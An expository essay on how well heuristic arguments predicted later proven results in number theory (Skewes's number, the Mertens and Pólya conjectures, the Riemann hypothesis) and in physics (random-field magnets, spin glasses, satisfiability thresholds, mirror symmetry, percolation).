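The bias in the last digits of consecutive primes is easy to see in any long table of primes. Other false conjectures in number theory hold for every number anyone has checked, but mathematicians learned from theory that they were false. A heuristic argument gives the right answer in each of these cases, though sometimes for a poor reason.

### Gauss's estimate and Skewes's number

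As a boy, Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that the primes near x have a density of about 1/ln x. Adding up this density gives an estimate, written li(x), of π(x), the number of primes up to x. The estimate has been slightly too high in every case checked. Granville and Martin, in *Prime Number Races*, give an excess of 753 at x = 10^8 and 1,932,355,207 at x = 10^22. According to *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (2025), computers have confirmed that li(x) is greater than π(x) for every x up to 10^19.

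In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often, but his proof did not show where. In 1933 Stanley Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, showed that the first reversal comes before 10^(10^(10^34)). Carter Bays and Richard Hudson lowered the bound to about 1.3982 × 10^316 in 1999. Granville and Martin find Bays and Hudson's reasons for placing the first reversal there compelling, although Bays and Hudson also listed earlier candidates, beginning near 10^176.

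Riemann's formula explains both the long lead and the reversals. In an approximate form, which depends on the Riemann hypothesis, it is

(li(x) − π(x)) / (√x/ln x) ≈ 1 + 2 × [sin(γ₁ ln x)/γ₁ + sin(γ₂ ln x)/γ₂ + …]

The 1 comes from the squares of primes, which also cause Chebyshev's bias. Each γ is the height of a zero of the zeta function, and the first three are about 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01. For π(x) to exceed li(x), the waves have to add up to less than −1. The first wave never goes below −0.14, and even if the first twenty reached their lowest points together, they would add up to only −0.98.

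The heuristic argument assumes that the frequencies are unrelated. The waves then behave like clock hands turning at unrelated speeds, which eventually come close to every possible arrangement. Because the sizes of the waves add up to infinity, reversals must happen, but they are rare. On this assumption, Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated that π(x) exceeds li(x) for only about one part in four million of x, measured on a logarithmic scale.

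A table of the excess of li(x) over π(x) is misleading on its own because the excess keeps growing. Divided by √x/ln x, the excess is 1.39 at 10^8 and 0.98 at 10^22, so it stays close to the 1 in the formula and li(x)'s lead is not becoming more secure. Cramér's random set of integers correctly predicts that π(x) must sometimes exceed li(x), but wrongly predicts that it does so about half the time.

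Bays and Hudson used the corresponding formula for the remainders of primes on division by 4 to predict that remainder 1 would take the lead near 1.4898 × 10^12, and a computer search found the change at 1,488,478,427,089. On division by 3, where the usual leader is ahead for a larger share of the time, the lead first changes at 608,981,813,029. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* proves that π(x) exceeds li(x) for at least 10^154 consecutive integers near 10^316. These counterexamples make up only about one in 10^162 of the integers up to that point.

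### The Mertens conjecture

The function M(x) covers the numbers up to x that are not divisible by any square above 1. It equals the count of those with an even number of prime factors minus the count of those with an odd number. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a 50-page table of M(x) up to 10,000 and concluded that |M(x)| is "very probably" always below √x for x above 1. Robert von Sterneck extended the table to 5 million and conjectured a limit of √x/2 for x above 200. Odlyzko and te Riele report in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* that M(x) first exceeds von Sterneck's limit at x = 7,725,030,629, where M(x) is 43,947 and the limit is about 43,946.

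Odlyzko and te Riele proved in 1985 that Mertens's conjecture is false, but nobody has found a number that breaks his limit. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, calculated M(x) for every x up to 10^16. The 1985 proof relies on the fact that M(x)/√x is also a sum of waves, with the same frequencies as before but different sizes. Odlyzko and te Riele calculated the first 2,000 zeros of the zeta function to about 100 digits, then used a new algorithm to search for a value of ln x at which many of the largest waves nearly peak together. This showed that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 for arbitrarily large x.

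A simple random model correctly predicts that Mertens's conjecture fails, although the table suggested it was true. Suppose that each number without a square factor adds or subtracts 1 according to a coin toss. The total is then a random walk, and by a standard theorem its ratio to √x eventually exceeds any given bound with probability 1. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) comments that the disproof is therefore hardly surprising.

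However, the random walk describes M(x) poorly in other respects. The walk's typical size is about 0.78√x, so it would exceed Mertens's limit about a fifth of the time, and its chance of staying within the limit up to 10^16 is well below one in a million. The real M(x) is typically less than a quarter as large. The tables that misled Mertens were therefore also evidence against the random walk.

Albert Ingham gave a better argument in 1942. He showed that if the Mertens conjecture were true, whole-number multiples of the frequencies would have to add up to zero in infinitely many ways. Nobody could think of a reason for such relations, and Paul Bateman and several colleagues looked for simple ones among the first few frequencies and found none. The no-coincidence principle therefore suggested that the conjecture was false, and most experts expected this long before it was disproved in 1985.

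### Why the failures come so late

Finding a point where N waves with unrelated frequencies are all near their peaks usually requires searching a range of ln x that grows exponentially with N, so a search up to x can find only about ln ln x waves aligned. The later waves are weaker, so the combined height of N aligned waves grows only like a power of ln N. The largest swings up to x should therefore grow like a power of ln ln ln x.

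The function ln ln ln x is about 1.3 at 10^19 and 1.9 at 10^316, and it reaches 5 only when x has about 10^64 digits. Granville and Martin quote Daniel Shanks's remark that it "goes to infinity with great dignity." Ng's *The distribution of the summatory function of the Möbius function* gives a probabilistic argument that the largest values of M(x)/√x grow like (ln ln ln x)^(5/4). For the weighted count of primes, an unpublished argument by Hugh Montgomery gives an exponent of 2 instead of 5/4. Both rates depend on unproved assumptions about the zeros of the zeta function.

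Extrapolating from computed values is unreliable when growth is this slow. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune fitted the peaks of M(x)/√x to the rule ½√(ln ln ln x), which puts the first counterexample to the Mertens conjecture near e^(5.15 × 10^23). Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, proved that there is one below e^(1.96 × 10^19), so the predicted exponent was at least 26,000 times too large. They think this seriously damages the rule. Yet at their counterexample the rule gives a peak of 0.97 and the true value is about 1.01, so an error of only 3 or 4 per cent in the peak's height led to the much larger error in its predicted location.

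### Pólya's conjecture

Computers did eventually find a counterexample to Pólya's closely related conjecture of 1919. Let L(x) be the number of integers up to x with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, minus the number with an odd number. The conjecture is that L(x) is never positive for x ≥ 2.

A coin-toss model would make L(x) positive about half the time, so it predicts that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain why it holds for so long. The wave formula explains this better, because it puts L(x)/√x at about −0.68 plus a sum of waves, and the conjecture holds until that sum exceeds 0.68. Ingham's argument applies here too, because the sum could stay below 0.68 forever only if the waves' frequencies were related.

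C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, again without an explicit counterexample. R. Sherman Lehman found one in 1960, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257. Near that point the steady term is about −20,600, and L(x) reaches only +829 before it turns negative again. Fewer than one in 2,500 of the numbers up to the end of this stretch are counterexamples. A complete search finds them, but checking a thousand random numbers below a billion would probably miss them all.

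### Two conjectures that conflict

In 1923 Hardy and Littlewood made two conjectures about primes that cannot both be true. One is their formula for how often twin primes and larger patterns occur. It implies that a pattern occurs infinitely often unless some small prime blocks it, as 2 blocks x and x + 1. The other, usually called the second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, is that for x and y of at least 2,

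π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y)

The second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is that y consecutive numbers starting further along never contain more primes than the numbers from 1 to y. It sounds plausible because primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and no computation has found a counterexample.

Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards found the conflict in 1973 by centring the interval on zero. Primes thin out, so the first half of the numbers up to y contains more of them than the second half. The primes up to y/2 together with their negatives therefore form a pattern with more members than there are primes up to y. For y = 1,000,000, the pattern has 83,076 members, while there are 78,498 primes up to a million. The smallest primes have to be dropped so that nothing blocks the pattern, but for large enough y this removes fewer members than the symmetry adds. If the pattern formula is right, the remaining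 pattern occurs infinitely often among the primes, and each occurrence contradicts the second conjecture.

Thomas Engelsma later found an unblocked pattern of 447 numbers within a stretch of 3,159, one more than the 446 primes up to 3,159. The formula suggests that the pattern first occurs among the primes between about 10^174 and 10^1198, so no direct search will find it.

Experts favor the pattern formula over the second conjecture because the formula has a heuristic derivation. Its correction for each small prime follows from a known fact about remainders, and the counts of pairs and triples it predicts match the tables. The only evidence for the second conjecture is the tables, which stop far short of where the formula predicts a failure. But the formula has never been tested on patterns of hundreds of primes, so experts who favor it are trusting the derivation well outside its tested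 range.

### Matching a predicted number

Tables can be much stronger evidence when a heuristic argument predicts the numbers in them. For example, Hardy and Littlewood's method estimates how many ways an even number can be written as a sum of two primes. For 100,000 it gives about 810, and the exact count is 810. For 1,000,000 it gives about 5,417, and the exact count is 5,402.

Gowers thinks such tables leave virtually no room for doubt about Goldbach's conjecture, partly because they support a claim about the whole random model, and a more general claim could be false in more ways. Checking that a number near 4 × 10^18, where the search for exceptions stopped, is a sum of two primes is a much weaker test. The model predicts more than 10^15 ways to write such a number as a sum of two primes, so at least one would almost certainly exist even if the prediction were a million times too high.

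A quantitative check can also reveal that a pattern will fail. The numbers e^(π√43), e^(π√67) and e^(π√163) fall short of whole numbers by only about 2.2 × 10^(−4), 1.3 × 10^(−6) and 7.5 × 10^(−13). In each case the shortfall is close to 196,884 divided by the number itself. The theory that explains these near-misses predicts this size and shows that the shortfall is never zero. All three occur because the number systems built from √−43, √−67 and √−163 have unique factorisation.

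### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Granville and Martin give the equivalent statement that Gauss's estimate li(x) is never off by more than √x ln x when x is at least 3. In 2021 David Platt and Tim Trudgian published a check showing that all of the more than 12 trillion zeros up to height 3 × 10^12 have real part 1/2.

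Andrew Odlyzko, who had helped to disprove the Mertens conjecture, had good reason to distrust this kind of evidence. The number of zeros up to height T follows a smooth formula plus an irregular term, S(T). While S(T) is small, the zeros are spaced fairly regularly, so two of them are unlikely to meet and move off the line. The typical size of S(T) grows like the square root of ln ln T. It is about 0.4 at the height where Platt and Trudgian stopped, and it reaches 1 only when T has more than 160 million digits. The computed zeros may therefore all come from a region where a failure would be unlikely even if the hypothesis were false.

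Enrico Bombieri relied on theory as well as computation in his official description of the Riemann hypothesis for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Mathematicians had proved that more than 40 per cent of the zeros are on the predicted line. They had also proved versions of the hypothesis for equations over finite fields, where arithmetic uses only finitely many numbers. André Weil proved the case of curves, and Pierre Deligne proved the general case. nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia, describes Deligne's result as an important special case of the generalised hypotheses. These proofs show that a statement of this form can be true for a structural reason, but they did not carry over to the original zeta function.

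More precise numerical evidence appeared a few months before the proof. In *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alain Connes describes a procedure that uses only the primes below 13 and approximates the first 50 zeros with errors from about 10^(−3) to 2.6 × 10^(−55). Connes also proved that the approximate values lie exactly on the line. Agreement to dozens of decimal places from five primes is very hard to explain by chance. Connes suggested that a proof might come from showing that the approximations converge to the true zeros as more primes are added.

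The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separate programs then checked the steps, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false argument.

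The random-walk argument correctly predicts that Mertens's conjecture is false, even though it is wrong about the typical size of M(x). *Möbius Randomness and Dynamics* (Sarnak 2011) describes the Riemann hypothesis as equivalent to M(x) having the "usual randomness", meaning that it grows more slowly than x raised to any power above 1/2. A random walk meets this condition but exceeds Mertens's slightly stricter limit. The computed values of M(x) fit both conjectures, so they gave no reason to accept one and reject the other.

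The proof gives less support to using computed zeros as evidence. The zeros suggested the right answer, but the tables for li(x) or M(x) would have done the same if those conjectures had been true. Odlyzko questioned the strength of the evidence, not the hypothesis. Ingham's style of argument still depends on the unproved assumption that the heights of the zeros are unrelated, since the Riemann hypothesis only puts the zeros on a line.

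It is too early to say whether the finite-field analogy pointed to the real reason the Riemann hypothesis is true. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written proof is about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge has not released a readable explanation. If the proof turns out to resemble Deligne's, the analogy will have helped explain why the hypothesis is true, as well as correctly predicting that it is.

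## How physicists' derivations fared for disordered materials

Mathematicians usually have only one heuristic argument for a conjecture about primes, which they can check against tables of numbers. Physicists who studied impure magnets in the 1970s had two arguments about the same question, and the answers conflicted. In a related model, a single calculation gave a physically impossible answer. Mathematicians have since proved what happens in both models, so we can see how much warning there was that the faulty derivations were wrong.

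### Magnets with random fields

The Ising model is the simplest mathematical model of a magnet. Each point of a grid has a spin of +1 (up) or −1 (down), and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins are equal. Heat flips spins at random. On a one-dimensional grid, any amount of heat destroys the spins' overall alignment. In two or more dimensions, most spins stay aligned below a critical temperature. Physicists also study grids of four, five or six dimensions, because the mathematics is easier there.

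Real crystals contain impurities. In the random-field version of the Ising model, each point also has its own weak magnetic field, whose random direction and strength never change. *Four Lectures on the Random Field Ising Model* (Rychkov, 2023) describes how experimenters make such a material by replacing some of the iron in an iron fluoride crystal with zinc and applying a uniform field. Physicists wanted to know whether weak random fields are enough to destroy the order.

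Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma answered it in 1975 with a short estimate. Suppose that all the spins point up at zero temperature, and consider flipping a block that is L points across in a d-dimensional grid. The flip costs energy only at the surface of the block, where neighbours now disagree, so the cost is about J × L^(d−1), where J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours. The block contains L^d random fields. Because they are independent and as often up as down, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about h × L^(d/2), where h is the strength of a single field. If the sum happens to point down, flipping the block gains about that much energy. Therefore

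gain / cost ≈ (h/J) × L^(d/2) / L^(d−1) = (h/J) × L^(1 − d/2)

In three dimensions, flipping a block 100 points across adds about 10,000J of energy and releases about 1,000h. The ratio of energy released to energy added falls as blocks get larger, so weak fields cannot flip large blocks and the order survives. In one dimension, flipping the same block adds about J and releases about 10h, and larger blocks release even more. In two dimensions, the ratio is the same for every block size. At each size there is then a small chance that flipping a block around any given point lowers the energy, and since there is no limit to the size, such a flip will happen at some size. Imry and Ma concluded that order survives only above two dimensions.

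### Dimensional reduction

A year later, Imry and Ma published a second result, with Amnon Aharony, that supported the opposite conclusion. They wanted to calculate the critical exponents, numbers that describe how quickly quantities such as the typical size of an aligned region grow near the transition. They used perturbation theory, which writes the answer as a series in powers of the interaction strength and represents each term by diagrams.

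The MIT lecture notes *Random-Field Ising Model* explain the main step. Without random fields, fluctuations with a small wave number k have a strength of about 1/k² near the transition. Random fields raise this to about 1/k⁴, and the two extra powers of 1/k compensate for two extra dimensions of space. If one keeps only the diagrams that grow fastest at long distances, the series for the random-field magnet in d dimensions is therefore the same, term by term, as the series for the pure magnet in d − 2 dimensions. This is called dimensional reduction. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi and Nicolas Sourlas traced it to a hidden supersymmetry, a symmetry between ordinary variables and variables whose product changes sign when their order is swapped.

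This rule implied that the random-field magnet in three dimensions should behave like the pure magnet in one dimension, which has no order at any temperature above zero. Arbitrarily weak random fields would then destroy order in three dimensions, contrary to the Imry–Ma argument.

*Lower Critical Dimension of the Random-Field Ising Model* (Imbrie, 1984) reported that both answers had supporters. Dimensional reduction held to every order of perturbation theory, and researchers had also found versions of it that didn't use perturbation theory, including a rigorous one. The Imry–Ma argument was a rough estimate with two obvious gaps. Imry pointed out that it showed only that order needs more than two dimensions, because something other than single flipped blocks might destroy order in three dimensions.

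One gap in the argument concerned the number of possible regions. In three dimensions, the chance that the fields inside a given region of size L are strong enough to flip it is about e^(−cL), for some constant c. But the number of regions of that size, counting every irregular shape, grows much faster, like e^(c′L²). If the regions were independent, some would be certain to flip. By 1984, Daniel Fisher, Jürg Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer, and separately John Chalker, had dealt with this problem. Most of these regions contain nearly the same points, and so have nearly the same total field, which means there are far fewer independent chances than shapes. Presuming independence would have counted against the correct answer here.

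The argument's other gap was that it ignored smaller regions that have flipped back inside a flipped region, which change the energy. One physicist had recently argued that this effect destroys order in three dimensions. In *The Ground State of the Three-Dimensional Random-Field Ising Model*, Imbrie (1985) closed the gap with an exact formula for the lowest energy. The formula adds up contributions from separate regions, and each contribution depends only on the nearby fields. Imbrie then worked from small regions to large ones, proving at each step that flipped regions of one size are rare if smaller ones are. This proved that at zero temperature, for weak fields of strength ε, a given spin points the wrong way with probability at most e^(−C/ε²) for some constant C, however large the grid.

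So there is order in three dimensions, as the simpler argument implied. Jean Bricmont and Antti Kupiainen extended the proof to low nonzero temperatures in 1988. In 1990, Michael Aizenman and Jan Wehr proved that arbitrarily weak random fields destroy order in two dimensions, which confirmed the rest of the Imry–Ma prediction.

### What perturbation theory missed

Parisi and Sourlas had already noted that their result is exact only if the equations for the magnet have a single solution for each arrangement of the random fields. At low temperatures there can be many solutions, because a region may settle either up or down. Imbrie pointed out that this condition excludes the case of most interest.

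Rychkov locates the failure in the diagrams that the derivation drops. They are negligible near six dimensions, but nobody had shown that they stay negligible in lower ones. The neglected interactions can be tested one at a time. Each has a scaling dimension, a number that determines how its effect changes with distance, and it matters at long distances only if this number is below d. To second order, Rychkov, Apratim Kaviraj and Emilio Trevisani use the following formula for one of these interactions:

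Δ = 12 − 3(6 − d) − (7/9)(6 − d)²

This gives 12 in six dimensions and about 8.2 in five, so the interaction doesn't affect long-distance behaviour there. In four dimensions it gives about 2.9, which is below 4, so the interaction matters and the supersymmetry breaks down. Allowing for uncertainty in the higher terms, they estimate that dimensional reduction fails below about 4.5 dimensions. In 1985, John Cardy had found the change of variables behind this calculation. In *Slava Rychkov and collaborators find new results on the Random Field Ising* (2022), a press release from IHES, Rychkov's institute near Paris, Cardy said he should have tried the calculation years ago, but that it had "looked too daunting".

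Simulations agree with this estimate. Fytas, Martín-Mayor and colleagues (2016), in *Restoration of dimensional reduction in the random–field Ising model at five dimensions*, found the lowest-energy arrangement of spins for 10 million random samples at each setting, on five-dimensional grids of up to 17 million spins. The exponent for the size of aligned regions was 0.626, which matches the pure magnet's 0.630 in three dimensions to within the error of about 0.015. In four dimensions the random-field value is about 0.87, compared with exactly 1 for the pure magnet in two dimensions. So dimensional reduction appears to hold in five dimensions and fails in four and three.

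Physicists still disagree about why dimensional reduction fails in low dimensions. Fytas and colleagues favour the explanation that copies of the system attract each other and form bound states, which perturbation theory cannot represent at any order. These states form more easily in low dimensions. Gilles Tarjus and Matthieu Tissier used a different method and found that the failure begins below about 5.1 dimensions, and *Activated dynamics in the quantum random field Ising model* (2026) uses their figure. Two earlier analyses concluded that dimensional reduction fails everywhere below six dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with the five-dimensional simulations.

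### Branched polymers

Parisi and Sourlas used the same reasoning in 1981 for branched polymers, long molecules that split like trees. They predicted that the exponents in d dimensions match those of the simpler Lee–Yang model in d − 2 dimensions. This time the prediction agrees with simulations in every dimension from two to eight.

In 2003, David Brydges and John Imbrie proved an exact identity between certain branched polymers and a gas of repelling particles in two fewer dimensions, so they did not have to drop any diagrams. In *Dimensional reduction for directed branched polymers* (2004), Imbrie proved a similar identity for polymers that grow in a preferred direction, where the reduction is by one dimension instead of two. He wrote that the failure of dimensional reduction for magnets "underscores the importance of having an exact result".

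Rychkov thinks people overstate what Brydges and Imbrie proved. Their model uses one function to weight the distance between linked units of the polymer and another for unlinked units, and the identity requires the first to be the derivative of the second. This condition builds in the supersymmetry. Nobody has proved that the result holds when the condition is slightly violated, and the proof doesn't cover ordinary polymers on a grid. For those, the best evidence besides simulation is a calculation by Kaviraj and Trevisani, who found no neglected interaction that becomes important in any dimension. The derivation for polymers was therefore no more careful than the one for magnets, and it gave the right answer because the terms it dropped happened to stay small.

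### The replica method

In a spin glass, the couplings between spins are random. Some pairs have lower energy when their spins are equal and others when they are opposite, and no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model in which each spin interacts with all the others, and tried to solve it exactly.

The quantity they needed was the average of ln Z over the random couplings. Z is the partition function, a sum over all arrangements of spins in which arrangements with lower energy count for more. Averaging a logarithm is hard. Averaging Z^n for a whole number n is much easier, because Z^n describes n copies, or replicas, of the system with the same couplings. The replica method links the two by the identity

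average of ln Z = limit, as n → 0, of (average of Z^n − 1) / n

The identity is correct. The heuristic step is to find a formula for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then use it for n close to 0. The whole-number values alone do not justify this, because adding sin(πn) to the average of Z^n would leave them all unchanged but shift the limit by π. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, describes a second unproved step, swapping the order in which n goes to 0 and N goes to infinity.

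Sherrington and Kirkpatrick also had to assume how the replicas are related, and they assumed that every pair has the same overlap, q. The overlap of two replicas is the average, over all sites, of the product of their spins, so it is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The assumption seemed natural because the replicas are interchangeable.

The resulting formula is correct at high temperatures, but as the temperature falls to zero it gives an entropy of −1/(2π), or about −0.16, per spin. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of arrangements available to the system, so it cannot be negative. The formula's error in the energy is much harder to notice. It gives a lowest energy of about −0.80 per spin, and the correct value is about −0.76. Anyone who had compared only energies with a rough simulation might have accepted the solution. In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David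 Thouless found that the assumption of equal overlaps is unstable below a certain temperature, which depends on the external magnetic field.

Parisi proposed a repair in 1979. He divided the replicas into blocks, divided each block into smaller blocks, and continued without limit. The overlap of two replicas then depends on the smallest block that contains both. When n goes to 0, the sizes of these blocks become numbers between 0 and 1, which makes no literal sense. The calculation nevertheless gives a definite formula, in which a distribution of overlaps replaces the single number q. It also implies that the system's low-temperature states form a kind of family tree, so that for any three typical states, the two smallest of the three overlaps between them are equal.

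The proof of Parisi's formula avoids taking n to 0. Francesco Guerra gradually transformed the spin glass into a simpler random system with a tree structure, and showed that putting any distribution of overlaps into Parisi's formula gives an upper bound on the average of ln Z per spin. In 2006, 27 years after Parisi proposed the formula, Michel Talagrand proved that the lowest of these bounds is the exact value. Dmitry Panchenko extended the formula to more general spin glasses and proved that the family tree follows from certain identities between overlaps.

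Several finer predictions have been proved since 2025. Physicists expected the distribution of overlaps to fill a whole interval at every temperature below the critical one, which would mean that a finite number of block levels is never enough. *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025) proved this just below the critical temperature, the first such proof for any spin glass whose spins are +1 or −1. *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026) proved it for every temperature between zero and the critical one when there is no external field. Physicists had also calculated that, close to zero temperature, about 0.548 of the distribution lies below the largest overlap, and Lopatto proves that this share is always less than 0.586. *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (Chen, 2026) covers zero temperature with a proof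 that ChatGPT 5.6 produced.

The 1978 instability calculation has also held up. *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026) proved that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's original solution is correct wherever de Almeida and Thouless had found it stable. Aukosh Jagannath and Ian Tobasco gave de Almeida and Thouless's rule a natural extension to models in which spins interact in larger groups as well as in pairs, but explicit counterexamples have since shown that the extended rule is not always right.

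### Satisfiability thresholds

Parisi's methods also apply to a problem in computer science. A random 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, gives a required value for each, and holds if at least one of them has its required value. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of values makes every clause hold. Such an assignment almost always exists when there are few clauses and almost never exists when there are many.

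A simple heuristic puts the change at 5.19 clauses per variable. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so with αn clauses the expected number of assignments that satisfy all of them is

2^n × (7/8)^(αn)

The expected number of solutions falls below one when α, the number of clauses per variable, exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. But this average is misleading because a few rare formulas have an enormous number of solutions. With 1,000 variables and 4.5 clauses per variable, the expected number is about 10^40, although mathematicians have proved that almost all large formulas with that ratio have no solutions.

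Physicists allowed for this by adapting Parisi's theory. A first version that assumed replica symmetry gave about 4.6, which is too high. A later version with one level of blocks gave 4.267, close to the value found in computer experiments. *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026) notes that algorithms from the same theory are still among the best known for such problems.

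In 2015 Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that the physicists' formula gives the exact threshold when each clause names k variables, for every k above some large constant. For large k, the threshold is close to 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, only half a clause per variable below the simple estimate, so the physicists got a very small correction right. The theorem does not cover k = 3, where proofs published by 2009 place the change between about 3.52 and 4.49. The 4.267 figure therefore rests on the physicists' derivation, on simulations and on the success of the same method for large k.

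### Contradictions and rival derivations

The first spin-glass solution contradicted itself, because it implied that there was less than one possible arrangement. This was useful because it made it clear that something was wrong. De Almeida and Thouless soon found an instability that showed which assumption was faulty, and Parisi repaired the solution within four years of the original paper.

The dimensional reduction calculation contained no such warning. It was consistent, and its prediction that random fields always disorder a three-dimensional magnet was physically possible. The only sign of trouble was that the Imry–Ma argument gave a different answer. This showed that at least one of the two derivations was wrong, but not which one, and it took eight years to settle the question with a proof. In the meantime, someone who judged the arguments by their technical strength would probably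 have chosen the wrong one.

The number of derivations would have been no better a guide to whether dimensional reduction was correct. There were several, but they mostly confirmed that supersymmetry implies the reduction, which was true. The weak point was the assumption that the magnet has the supersymmetry. The Imry–Ma argument was stronger evidence than another derivation of the same kind because it used neither supersymmetry nor the series. Successful tests of the method's predictions, which many physicists take as a reason to trust a method, would not have helped either if they had come from five dimensions, where dimensional reduction appears to work.

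For satisfiability, computer experiments pointed to the error by putting the threshold well below both 5.19 and 4.6, and proofs later ruled out both values. This kind of check is possible only when somebody can run typical cases of realistic size. The generalised de Almeida–Thouless rule is a more worrying example, because it took explicit counterexamples to show that it was wrong. The fact that a derivation is consistent and has no rival is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, unless people have tried to derive the same result from different assumptions.

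## How physicists' predictions fared in geometry, critical phenomena and turbulence

Physicists took eight years to learn which of their two arguments about random-field magnets was right. In 1991 string theorists and geometers had a similar disagreement about a problem in pure geometry. It lasted only a few months, and the geometers had made the mistake.

### Counting curves on the quintic threefold

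A quintic threefold is the set of solutions of a polynomial equation of degree five in a space of four complex dimensions. String theorists studied such shapes because the extra dimensions their theory requires might be curled up in one. Geometers wanted to count the rational curves of each degree in a typical quintic threefold. (A rational curve is one that polynomials in a single variable can trace out.) They had known since the nineteenth century that it contains 2,875 lines, the curves of degree one. In 1986 Sheldon Katz counted 609,250 conics, the curves of degree two. The work gets much harder with each degree, and nobody had counted the cubics.

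Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes predicted the numbers for all degrees at once. David Morrison explained their method to mathematicians in *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*. The calculation concerns a Yukawa coupling, which measures how strongly certain particles interact. For strings on the quintic, it depends on the threefold's size through a variable q, and every curve contributes to it:

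coupling = 5 + the sum over d = 1, 2, 3, … of n_d × d³ × q^d / (1 − q^d)

Here n_d is the number of curves of degree d. The formula is no help on its own, because nobody knew these numbers. But Brian Greene and Ronen Plesser had argued that a different threefold, the quintic's mirror, gives the same physics. Curves don't contribute to the coupling on the mirror, so it can be found by solving a differential equation. After a change of variable, the solution begins

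5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

The coefficient of q is n₁, which matches the number of lines. The coefficient of q² is n₁ + 8n₂, which gives the right number of conics. The coefficient of q³ is n₁ + 27n₃, so there should be 317,206,375 cubics.

Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme counted the cubics by conventional geometry, with the help of a computer, and got 2,682,549,425. They then found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave 317,206,375.

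There was good reason to side with the physicists even before the error came to light. The evidence against them was a single number from a new program, while their method had given the right numbers of lines and conics and kept producing whole numbers. Finding n₂, n₃, n₄ and n₅ means dividing by 8, 27, 64 and 125. If the coefficients had been arbitrary whole numbers, all four divisions would have come out exactly only about once in 1.7 million times. This makes a slip in the calculation unlikely, though it doesn't show that the results count curves.

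Other threefolds provided further tests. In *Picard-Fuchs equations and mirror maps for hypersurfaces*, Morrison applied the method to a threefold built from two copies of ordinary complex space joined along a surface of degree eight. The method predicted that it contains 29,504 curves of the simplest kind. These curves come in pairs, one pair for each line that touches the surface at four points, so there should be 14,752 such lines. Steven Kleiman then found a nineteenth-century formula by Hermann Schubert that gives the same number.

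Maxim Kontsevich later confirmed the prediction of 242,467,530,000 curves of degree four. In 1996 Alexander Givental proved the formula for every degree, and Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau also proved it in 1997.

The physicists derived their coupling from an integral over all possible motions of a string, which nobody could define rigorously. They also assumed that the quintic and its mirror remain physically equivalent as their sizes and shapes vary. The proofs rely instead on symmetries of the space around the quintic, so they confirm the numbers but not the physical reasoning. The proofs also concern "virtual" numbers, which can differ from a literal count. In degree ten, for example, the virtual number includes extra contributions from curves of degree five that cross themselves.

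### Percolation and conformal invariance

Percolation is a model of how fluid spreads through a porous material. In one example, a coin toss decides whether each hexagon of a honeycomb is black or white. The critical probability of black is 1/2. Below this value, all connected black clusters are finite, and above it there is an infinite one.

Physicists expect a critical pattern in the plane to be conformally invariant, which means its large-scale statistics don't change under distortions that preserve angles. In 1992 John Cardy used this idea to derive a formula for the probability that a black path crosses a region from one side to the other. Stanislav Smirnov proved the formula and the invariance for the honeycomb pattern in 2001. Smirnov, Wendelin Werner and others later proved many of the exponents physicists had predicted. For example, the probability that a black path connects a given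 hexagon to distance R falls like R^(−5/48).

These methods didn't yield one exponent, which describes the probability that two separate black paths lead from near a given point to distance R. According to Quanta Magazine's *Maze Proof Establishes a Backbone for Statistical Mechanics* (2024), Vincent Beffara and Pierre Nolin had simulations by 2007 that put it at about 0.35. This was suspiciously close to 17/48, or 0.3542, which is the sum of 5/48 and 1/4, where 1/4 is the exponent for one black path and one white path. Exponents add when probabilities multiply, so 17/48 would have meant that the probability behaves like a product of two known ones.

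In 2023, Nolin and three colleagues proved that the exponent is irrational, with a value of about 0.3567. The near match with 17/48 was a coincidence, and not a very surprising one, since a random number has about a one in four chance of being this close to a multiple of 1/48. Nobody had derived 17/48 from a theory before seeing the simulations, so its agreement with the simulations was much weaker evidence than the agreement of the curve counts.

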